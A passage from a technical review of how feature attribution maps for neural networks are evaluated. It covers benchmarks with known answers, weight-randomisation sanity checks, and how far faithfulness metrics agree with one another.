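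The warning is sensible, but the experiment compares attributions that explain the probe with effects in GPT-2, a different system. A perfect explanation of the probe would still score badly if the probe relied on components that GPT-2 does not use to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

Xie and Al-Moubayed's results also show that inactive components can distort tests of sparse components. Most components are inactive for any given sentence, and setting an inactive component to zero changes nothing. With the non-linear probe, SHAP scores for the individual sentence appeared to predict effect sizes far better than scores averaged over many sentences (0.345 against −0.223). When only active components were considered, the order reversed (0.077 against 0.371), because the scores for individual sentences had mainly reflected which components were active. Dreyer and colleagues avoided this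 problem by drawing their random baseline only from active components.

### Activations that the decision ignores

A hidden layer can encode much that doesn't affect the predicted class, such as the lighting or the colour of a wall. Masking the wall then changes the activations but not the prediction, so only a representation measure registers an effect, not an output measure. The representation measure is better for a search engine that might return images with similar walls, but it credits irrelevant pixels when the goal is to explain why a classifier predicted "dog". Crabbé and van der Schaar found that attribution maps for a digit classifier's last hidden layer correlated at only 0.32 to 0.44 with maps for encoders trained to repair or reproduce the same digits.

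At the last hidden layer, a tester could reduce this problem by weighting each unit's change by the weight $w_i$ that the classification head gives it for the class:

$$c_i = w_i\,(h_i - \tilde h_i)$$

Units that the head ignores have a weighted change of zero. In the first example, where (4, 0) became (0, 4) and both weights were 1, the weighted changes are 4 and −4. They sum to zero, the change in the logit, but the separate values still show that the activation moved from one unit to the other. Retraining the head on masked images instead tests whether the changed activations still distinguish the classes.

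Earlier layers have no such simple weights, and the result can depend on which layer is tested. In the first block of ResNet50, Zhang and McMillan measured nearly equal mean squared errors for their unfiltered optimised maps (0.045) and Integrated Gradients (0.046). In the last block, the optimised maps had a much larger error than Integrated Gradients (1.494 compared with 0.817).

A later layer can be the wrong choice, though, because a network discards information gradually. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* trained a small network to predict, from the hidden states up to a given layer, which words a model did not need. One question was where an American football team had practised, and the passage also named the team's hotel. The 24-layer model needed 13 to 16 layers before its hidden states showed that the hotel was irrelevant. Removing the hotel's name would therefore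 disturb the earlier layers of a model that was working properly, and a tester who measured there would count the name as important.

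## Tests with known answers

Most of the tests described so far score attribution maps without a known correct map for comparison. Shah and colleagues partly avoided this problem by placing a meaningless pattern beside each handwritten digit, because a faithful map should not highlight the pattern. Other researchers have built benchmarks around the same idea, controlling the images, the classifier or both so that part of the correct attribution is known from the design.

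### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, at random positions on photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations, so neither label predicts the other. They trained one ResNet50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

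The object classifier was right on 91.1% of the images. Its accuracy was 93.1% when grey replaced the scene, but only 9.7% when the object was missing. The scene classifier was right on 94.0%, with 95.5% when the object was missing and 9.8% when grey replaced the scene. Guessing would give 10%. The correct score for each pixel is still unknown, but the object clearly matters far more to the object classifier. A good attribution method should therefore have a high model contrast score:

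$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

where $G$ is the average attribution inside the object's outline.

Two further metrics need only one classifier. The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the pasted object gets a lower attribution than the part of the scene it covers. For the input independence rate, an optimiser adjusts a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene hardly changes any of the classifier's logits. The rate is the share of images in which adding the dog changes the attribution of the region it covers by less than 10%.

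Grad-CAM did well on all three metrics. The plain gradient did well on the two single-classifier metrics but had a low contrast score. Guided backpropagation traced the dog's edges whether or not the dog affected the classification. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave a dog that had no effect on the classification a much higher score than the scene behind it in over 80% of images.

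That last result is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. Suppose a linear classifier gives two pixels a weight of 1 each, and the dog brightens one by 3 and darkens the other by 3. The logit stays the same, but the scores from gradient times input correctly change by 3 and −3. Yang and Kim discard negative scores, so they would see only the increase.

They also trained ten scene classifiers, varying the number of scene classes that contained dogs from one to ten, to create a graded scale of the dog's importance. In practice the scale has about two levels. Removing the dog from bamboo forest images lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to six classes, and changed it by at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more.

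### Grid cells that cannot influence the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, built images in which most pixels cannot affect the explained logit. They started from an existing test, GridPG, which arranges four confidently classified photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the cell of the explained class:

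$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. However, a classifier might use the fur of a dog in one corner as evidence for another breed in the opposite corner. A faithful map would show this and therefore score lower.

In DiFull, the version by Rao and colleagues, each photograph passes separately through the convolutional layers to its own classification head. The other three cells then have no effect on the explained logit, so any attribution there is an error. One of those cells contains another photograph of the explained class, so the test also detects methods that highlight the class wherever it appears.

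Gradient-based methods and occlusion were almost perfect on DiFull, because the gradient in a disconnected cell is zero and covering the cell doesn't change the output. RISE did poorly, since a random mask that reveals the connected cell usually reveals parts of the others too. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class. For example, a feature map might have an activation of 2 in each of those cells, and a gradient of 1 in the connected cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.25 and multiplies it by the activations, so both cells get 0.5 and $L$ is 0.5.

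Rao and colleagues also compared methods at the same layer of the network. On GridPG, Integrated Gradients scored poorly at the input pixels but about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Some of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from explaining only the last stage of the network.

### Classifiers with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *AttributionLab* that training on controlled images does not guarantee that a classifier uses only the intended features, so they set the network's weights by hand.

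Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, did the same for a small convolutional classifier. Its first layer detects patterns of 3 by 3 pixels, and later layers combine these with AND, OR and NOT into larger patterns and then into five classes. They derive the correct map by tracing the class score back through the logic, where an AND passes full credit to each input and an OR divides the credit among its active inputs. They then multiply the credit by the detector's weights and, for positive evidence, by the pixel values.

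Integrated Gradients came closest to these maps, with a score of 0.94 out of 1, followed by gradient times input with 0.90. Grad-CAM scored 0.46 and LIME 0.41. The last step of the derivation closely resembles gradient times input, so the ranking partly reflects how Brandt and colleagues define a correct map. No method fully explained a class that depends on the absence of a pattern.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is modelled on unit tests in software engineering, which each check one small piece of a program's behaviour. Each of its hand-built networks shows one behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. The table gives the mean squared error between each method's scores and the correct ones.

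| Attribution method | Cancelling features | Interacting features | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

The two Shapley methods estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between them must come from estimation error in KernelSHAP.

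Other errors in the table are disagreements about what a correct score is. Suppose an input $x = 2$ is multiplied by 3 when a switch is on and by 1 when it is off. With the switch on, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues set $x$ to zero first and the switch second, so $x$ gets all 6 and the switch gets 0. Shapley values average over both orders, giving $x$ 4 and the switch 2. Many users would prefer the Shapley answer because the switch triples the output, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

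Lee and colleagues' design has a similar problem. They want methods to give credit to a meaningful zero, such as a heart rate of 0. But the formula in their appendix measures the effect of setting the feature to 0, so a feature that is already 0 gets no credit.

The most useful result was finding a bug in the DeepLIFT code in Captum, a popular library. In one network, some features add the same amount to every logit and so cannot affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features zero attribution, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it brought the error to 0. On a trained network the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so an ordinary evaluation would probably have missed the bug.

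### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 pictures of 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A program draws the birds, so it can leave out a beak without leaving a hole in the picture. Hesse and colleagues also left random parts out of half the training images, so a bird without a beak is a familiar input for the trained classifier. They accepted every species that fitted the remaining parts as a valid label for these images.

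To measure correctness, they remove one part at a time and compare the falls in the logit with the attribution inside each part:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation across the five parts of bird $n$. Random scores would average 0.5. Hesse and colleagues call this test the single-deletion protocol, and their later IDSDS metric applies the same idea to photographs.

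Other tests check whether keeping only the highlighted parts preserves the predicted species, and whether removing them changes it. Another test uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird, and checks whether the map for each species favours the parts that species shares with the bird. The overall score is the mean of the scores for completeness, correctness and sensitivity to the class.

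| Attribution method | Overall, VGG16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Overall, vision transformer | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

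The best method depends on the network. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the networks, the overall scores of the two methods they checked changed by at most 0.039, so chance is unlikely to explain Grad-CAM's drop from 0.86 to 0.69 between networks. LIME's overall score was only about 0.3 on every network because they treated its maps as yes-or-no maps, which get zero on two of the three components. Its score on the third, completeness, was 0.86 or more.

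Nearly every method scored lowest on correctness. On the ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 0.59, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. The low scores may not be due entirely to errors in the maps. There are 2,592 possible combinations of parts and only 50 species, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. Removing any one of them may hardly change the logit, as in the either-or classifier.

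### What a failure or a pass means

Yang and Kim argue that a method which fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones. This is plausible when the failure comes from a defect that would affect harder tests too, such as Captum's bug. But a hand-built network can also be harder to explain than a trained one. On cancelling features, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 for the hand-built network and 0.060 for a trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network concentrates the cancellation in a few units, whose gradients drop to zero, while training spreads it over many.

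Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull also depends on DiFull's design. An ordinary ResNet averages each feature map over the whole image just before its last layer, so the gradient at the last feature map is the same at every position and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. DiFull removes the averaging across cells, which creates differences in gradient that Grad-CAM ignores. The failure is a good reason to distrust Grad-CAM on networks where the gradient varies with position, but not on every network.

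Passing a designed test is even weaker evidence. The gradient-based methods that were almost perfect on DiFull did poorly at the input pixels on GridPG, where the whole grid can influence the output. Passing cannot show that a method will be faithful on an ordinary trained network, because the network may contain difficulties the test's designer didn't think of.

### Why an object's outline is not a known answer

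Many studies score attribution maps by their overlap with boxes or outlines that people have drawn around objects. Rao and colleagues point out that this assumes the classifier uses only what is inside the box. Lee and colleagues placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds to test what happens when this assumption fails. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, Integrated Gradients put 95% of its attribution inside the shape for a convolutional network. When some shapes usually appeared on particular backgrounds, the share dropped to 53%. The lower figure probably reflects what the network learned, so it isn't evidence that the map is wrong. For a vision transformer trained on the balanced images, the share was 68%, and we can't tell from the outline alone whether the transformer uses the background or the map is wrong.

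Akter and colleagues show how overlap can improve without clear evidence of greater faithfulness. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained a tumour classifier on these scans once normally and once with a reward for Grad-CAM maps that stay consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps |
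|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixel is inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole image regions | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap measures rose, but the masking results were mixed. Insertion improved, deletion worsened and the third masking test stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are smaller than the variation between groups of patients (0.06 to 0.07). The two columns also describe different classifiers, and masking scores depend on the classifier as well as the map. The study therefore gives no good reason to call the new maps more or less faithful.

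Both classifiers were right about pituitary tumours more than 94% of the time, but their maps put only 3% to 5% of the attribution inside the tumour. The surrounding anatomy helps to predict tumour type in this dataset, so a faithful map might well highlight it. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may also lower this share, because each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels of the scan and can easily extend past the edge of a small tumour.

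### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a check that works on an ordinary trained network. The check replaces the learned weights with random ones. A map that explains what the original network learned should then change, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. For a linear classifier, the gradient passes automatically because it is the list of weights.

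1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Give the last layer random weights, and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input, until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. A related check compares the attribution map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, were largely insensitive to these changes. Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation roughly recovers the input image, which explains this insensitivity.

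The result can depend on the similarity measure. Suppose the scores of four pixels change from (10, 1, 2, 3) to (10, 3, 2, 1). The Pearson correlation is 0.92, because the one large score stayed in place, but the rank correlation is 0.2. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) likewise reports higher Pearson than rank correlations for the same maps. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell almost to zero once the last layer was randomized and stayed there as more layers were randomized, so it did not distinguish a network with one random layer from a completely random one.

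The test result also depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, maps from a trained network and a random one may both trace the object because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one, so it passed the test.

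In 2023, Binder and colleagues criticised randomising layers from the output backwards. This order leaves the early layers intact, so channels with strong activations stay strong and are likely to still contribute substantially to the output. A faithful map of the partly random network should therefore partly resemble the original, and a method can score worse for showing this resemblance. They also found that uninformative random maps score very well on the check, because two sets of random scores don't resemble each other.

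Hedström and colleagues proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in 2024. Smooth MPRT averages each map over several noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, so that random speckle is less likely to be mistaken for sensitivity to the weights. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once, so there is no need to choose an order for randomising the layers. It measures how much the map's complexity rises rather than how similar the maps are, on the assumption that a map of a random network should be more disordered. A rise in complexity is evidence that the map depends on the weights, but not that it highlights the right pixels.

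### Known answers for the metrics

The hand-built classifier of Brandt and colleagues can also test the metrics, since a good metric should give its best scores to the maps closest to the correct ones. Deletion scores for the 14 methods ranged only from 0.13 to 0.18. The RISE maps had a cosine similarity of 0.0 to the correct maps, and Brandt and colleagues suspect that something had shifted them. Yet RISE tied for the best deletion score. Its insertion score of 0.94 was also higher than the 0.92 of Integrated Gradients, whose maps had a cosine similarity of 0.88.

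Faithfulness correlation may have depended mainly on the format of the attribution maps. Its scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.76, with Integrated Gradients highest. All seven methods that give one value per pixel scored 0.02 or less, while all seven that give a separate value for each colour channel scored at least 0.53. Gradient saliency scored 0.01, although its maps had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to the correct ones.

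On an ordinary network nobody has the correct map, but a tester can still compare a real map with a random one. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two maps:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

We write $u \succ v$ when map $u$ is more faithful than map $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ when the metric $F$ scores $u$ better than $v$. Chan and colleagues drew 8,000 texts for each dataset and classifier. For each text, they computed one map with a randomly chosen method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, and made another by giving every word a random score. They assumed that the method's map was more faithful than the random one. The percentages below are averages over three datasets.

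| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Runs of the classifier per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | at most 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | at most 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 | one per word |
| Faithfulness estimate | 66.9 | 71.0 | one per word |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | varies |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

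Monotonicity is the correlation between the attribution scores and the class probability as words are added back to the text, from least to most important. The figures in the last row are very low because ties count as failures. Removing one word seldom changes the label, so both maps usually get the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest diagnosticity and need few runs.

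Even comprehensiveness gave the random map an equal or better score in almost a quarter of pairs, which is a poor result on such an easy comparison. In some of these pairs, the real map may have been no better than chance. If the assumption that the real map is better is wrong in up to 10% of pairs, the estimate can be off by up to 10 percentage points. One of the methods also scores each word by removing it, which helps metrics that do the same. More importantly, researchers usually want a metric to rank two real maps, which is much harder than telling a real map from random scores.

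In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace the random scores with a subtler error. They edit a language model's knowledge to make two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, both versions answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one because its knowledge was edited to make Berlin the capital and the other because it was edited to make London the capital. An explanation that fits one version is therefore unfaithful to the other. All seven metrics they tested often did no better than chance. These metrics were for explanations written in natural language, so the result does not apply to attribution maps. The same kind of editing could provide a harder test for deletion or comprehensiveness, because the unfaithful map would also come from a real attribution method.

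## Whether the metrics agree with one another and with people

When nobody knows the correct attribution map, a tester can still check whether a metric gives consistent results. Psychologists cannot look up a person's true intelligence either, but they can check whether different examiners give the same person similar scores on an intelligence test. Consistency doesn't prove that a test measures the right thing, but an inconsistent test is of little use.

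Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this idea to three metrics, using a small convolutional network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Two were versions of AOPC, one removing the most relevant pixels first and the other the least relevant first, each for up to 100 pixels. The third was the faithfulness estimate, calculated from 100 randomly chosen pixels. They scored four attribution methods: gradient saliency, gradient times input, DeepSHAP (which approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT maps over several reference images) and deep Taylor decomposition (which passes the class score back through the layers and gives no negative scores). They also scored an edge detector that ignores the network.

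### Agreement between images

Each metric ranks the five maps of every image. Tomsett and colleagues measured how similar these rankings are from image to image with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are as mixed as random ones. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table shows alpha for each metric, with AOPC measured over 100 pixels.

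| Metric | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All the alpha values are well below 0.65. The highest, 0.48, depends partly on the edge detector, which was easy to distinguish because AOPC with the most relevant pixels perturbed first usually ranked it near the bottom. Without the edge detector, alpha falls to 0.37.

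Average scores can still be useful when alpha is low. With 10,000 images, Tomsett and colleagues could estimate the averages very precisely, so they could rank the methods for this network as a whole. But with a low alpha, the average ranking is a poor guide to which map to trust for a single image. Some of the variation may also be real. Gradient times input could be more faithful than saliency on some images and less faithful on others, and alpha cannot distinguish this from errors in the metric.

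### Agreement between methods

A metric's scores for two methods may also rise and fall together from image to image. Excluding the edge detector, the average correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67 for AOPC with the most relevant pixels first, and 0.13 to 0.18 for the faithfulness estimate.

Tomsett and colleagues treat a high correlation here as a sign of reliability, but it can also mean that the score depends more on the image than on the map. Suppose a classifier changes its prediction for one photograph when any few pixels are removed, but keeps its prediction for another until half the pixels are gone. Every map will get a higher AOPC on the first photograph. Edin and colleagues found the same dependence on the input when they calculated the highest and lowest possible AOPC for each text.

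### Agreement between metrics

If all three metrics measure faithfulness, a method that does well on an image by one metric should usually do well on that image by the others. The table gives the rank correlations across images for each method.

| Metrics compared | Saliency | Gradient times input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate and AOPC, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
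| Faithfulness estimate and AOPC, least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC, most and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, mean and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The signs of these correlations are easy to misread because AOPC measures how far the probability falls, so a high value is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are removed first. The negative correlations in the second row therefore represent weak agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues present them as a conflict. The correlation of 0.77 for DeepSHAP in the third row is a strong conflict, because the images on which it did best by one order of removal were mostly those on which it did worst by the other. Images for which removing any pixels lowers the probability would produce this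 pattern.

The average ranking of the methods also reversed with the order in which pixels were replaced. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input or DeepSHAP ranked highest, depending on the replacement colour. When the least relevant were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input ranked last.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that maps that follow edges give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing such areas with the mean colour removes little information. The second is that gradient times input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to evidence against the class, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. Removing this evidence should raise the class probability. But the network already gave 59% of the images a probability of at least 0.99, so the probability could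 hardly rise for those images, though damage from the replacement could still lower it. On the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random order.

### Results on eight datasets

Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and one dataset. Gevaert and colleagues repeated the analysis on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. MNIST and FashionMNIST contain small greyscale images; CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN contain small colour images; and ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365 contain large photographs.

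Besides deletion, insertion, infidelity and sensitivity-n, they included several less common metrics. Minimal subset deletion counts how many top-ranked pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes. Impact coverage measures how closely the top-ranked pixels match the area of a patch pasted onto a photograph to fool the classifier. Max-sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, so it concerns stability rather than faithfulness.

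Most of the correlations between different metrics were low. Scores from the same metric with different replacement values agreed much better. On ImageNet, for example, deletion scores using the mean colour correlated at 0.87 with those using blur and 0.85 with those using random values. For insertion, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.54. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that a tester can choose one suitable replacement value instead of trying many.

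This result is compatible with Blücher and colleagues' finding that replacement values often change the ranking of methods, because the two studies measured different things. For each method, Gevaert and colleagues calculated the correlation between metrics' scores across images, then averaged the correlations over methods. Suppose metric 1 gives method A scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on three images and method B scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Metric 2 gives A scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and B scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The metrics order the images identically for each method, so the average correlation is 1, but metric 1 ranks A above B on every image and metric 2 ranks B above A. A high correlation of this kind therefore does not justify using a single replacement value to rank methods.

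They also advise removing pixels in only one order, because the two orders gave them strongly correlated results. The same caution applies to this advice. On the network Tomsett and colleagues used, the two orders gave opposite rankings, and a tester who followed the advice would have seen only one of them.

Results from one dataset often did not hold on another. On MNIST, most methods beat random scores on nearly every metric. On FashionMNIST, whose images have the same size and format, Grad-CAM and related methods, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and some others did much worse than the rest. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP, which takes much more computation than DeepLIFT, did better than it on 60% to 80% of images by most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every metric.

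Results of the weight randomisation check also varied between datasets. XRAI, a method that scores regions instead of pixels, passed on MNIST, where its developers had tested it, but failed on other datasets. However, Gevaert and colleagues used a small network for the grey images, a ResNet20 for the small colour images and a ResNet18 for the large photographs, so differences between these groups may come from the network as well as the images.

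Gevaert and colleagues recommend a pilot study for each new application. The tester tries many metrics on a few images and keeps those that rank methods consistently but correlate weakly with one another. They also suggest comparing methods with a statistical test for paired scores, since an average can hide wide variation between images. The pilot study can remove erratic or redundant metrics, but it cannot show that the remaining ones measure faithfulness. Impact coverage, for instance, had the highest alpha, but it assumes that the classifier responds to the whole patch. If only a few pixels of the patch matter, a map that highlights only those will score low.

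### Redundant metrics and dummy maps

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared metrics using each method's average score. This shows more directly whether two metrics would lead a researcher to choose the same method. They tested 14 metrics on nine attribution methods, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one. They called two metrics potentially redundant if their Kendall's rank correlation was above 0.9, which means the metrics put at least 95% of the pairs of methods in the same order.

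Only two pairs of metrics passed this threshold, and neither measures faithfulness. One pair measures how concentrated a map is, and the other measures its average and maximum change under small changes to the input. Among the faithfulness metrics, faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate had correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 on ImageNet. No pair was significantly correlated in all three settings. But with so few methods to rank, only a strong correlation can reach significance, so the tests could easily have missed moderate agreement.

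Stassin and colleagues also scored three dummy maps: random values, the edges in the photograph and a fixed bright spot in the centre. None of them uses the classifier, so they expected every faithfulness metric to rank all three near the bottom. No metric did so in every setting. Pixel flipping gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50, and one version of monotonicity ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another.

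The central spot is not a fair dummy, because the subject of a photograph is usually near the centre. The random map is better. It probably ranks well under pixel flipping because scattered black pixels damage texture.

*M4*, a 2023 benchmark by Li, Du and colleagues, includes similar controls. It applies the same metrics to image classifiers and to language models that classify film reviews. Besides masking scores and infidelity, it has a consensus score and a synthetic score. The consensus score measures how closely a map resembles the average map from several classifiers. For the synthetic score, Li and colleagues train a classifier on images in which a small painted patch reverses the label, then measure how well the map picks out the patch. The table shows their results for ResNet-50.

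| Map | AOPC, most relevant first | Area between the two removal curves | Consensus | Infidelity (lower is better) | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.599 | 0.008 | not applicable | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

Each of the three real methods is best on at least one metric. Grad-CAM's AOPC is only 0.029 above that of random attributions, so nearly all of it reflects damage that removal does in any order. The area between the curves cancels most of this damage and separates random attributions from real ones much better. The synthetic metric also separates random from real attributions, but it cannot rank the three real methods because they all score close to the maximum.

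Across combinations of classifier and method, the consensus score had a correlation of 0.58 with the area between the curves and −0.59 with infidelity. Both correlations indicate agreement, because lower infidelity is better. But a correlation of 0.58 means that one score accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Substituting one score for another could therefore easily change which method ranks first, although Li and colleagues describe the three as potential alternatives to one another.

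The consensus score also has a serious weakness as a measure of faithfulness. Suppose eight classifiers recognise cows by the animal and a ninth recognises them by the grass. A faithful map of the ninth would highlight the grass, so it would differ from the average map and get a low consensus score.

### Unreliable metrics or different questions

The low correlations could mean that the metrics are poor instruments, or that they are reasonable instruments for measuring different things. Random error alone can make two measures of the same quantity appear unrelated. If $\rho$ is the true correlation and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of each score's variation that are not random error, the expected correlation is

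$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

If two metrics measure the same thing but half the variance in each one's scores is random error, their correlation will be about 0.5. Random error probably explains some of the low correlations for sensitivity-n on large photographs, where Gevaert and colleagues found a large share of noise. Such error cannot explain a conflict between two removal orders that both use the mean colour, because repeating either test gives the same score every time.

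The two readings also imply different remedies. A tester can reduce random error by averaging over more masks or images, but averaging metrics that answer different questions only hides the disagreement. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) uses separate metrics for different questions. For example, it has one for maps that explain why a classifier chose "sports car" rather than "convertible", and another for maps that explain why it chose a car of any kind rather than a truck.

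Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement comes from different questions. They describe each metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the map's favour, and how to combine the results. In their notation,

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $s$ is the model's score for the class, $\nu$ is the distribution from which the tester draws comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses the response to each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments. They rewrote eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five are below.

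| Metric | Altered input | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbation | The change in score matches the map's prediction | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random set of features replaced | The change rises with the sum of attribution scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Highlighted features removed | The score falls | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only highlighted features kept | The score stays high | Single comparison |
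| Insertion | Top features restored in steps | The score is high | Mean |

They then show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different map of the same prediction highest. They use the earlier four-feature model on which sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflicted. The model's score is 20 with all features present, and removing each feature on its own lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Infidelity uses these single removals, and the other two metrics use each map's top two features.

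| Attribution map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first map perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature but does worst on the other two metrics. Feature 1 is important when the other three features are present, yet features 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1. The example involves no sampling or noise, so more careful measurement would not make the metrics agree. The example proves that such reversals can happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen on trained networks.

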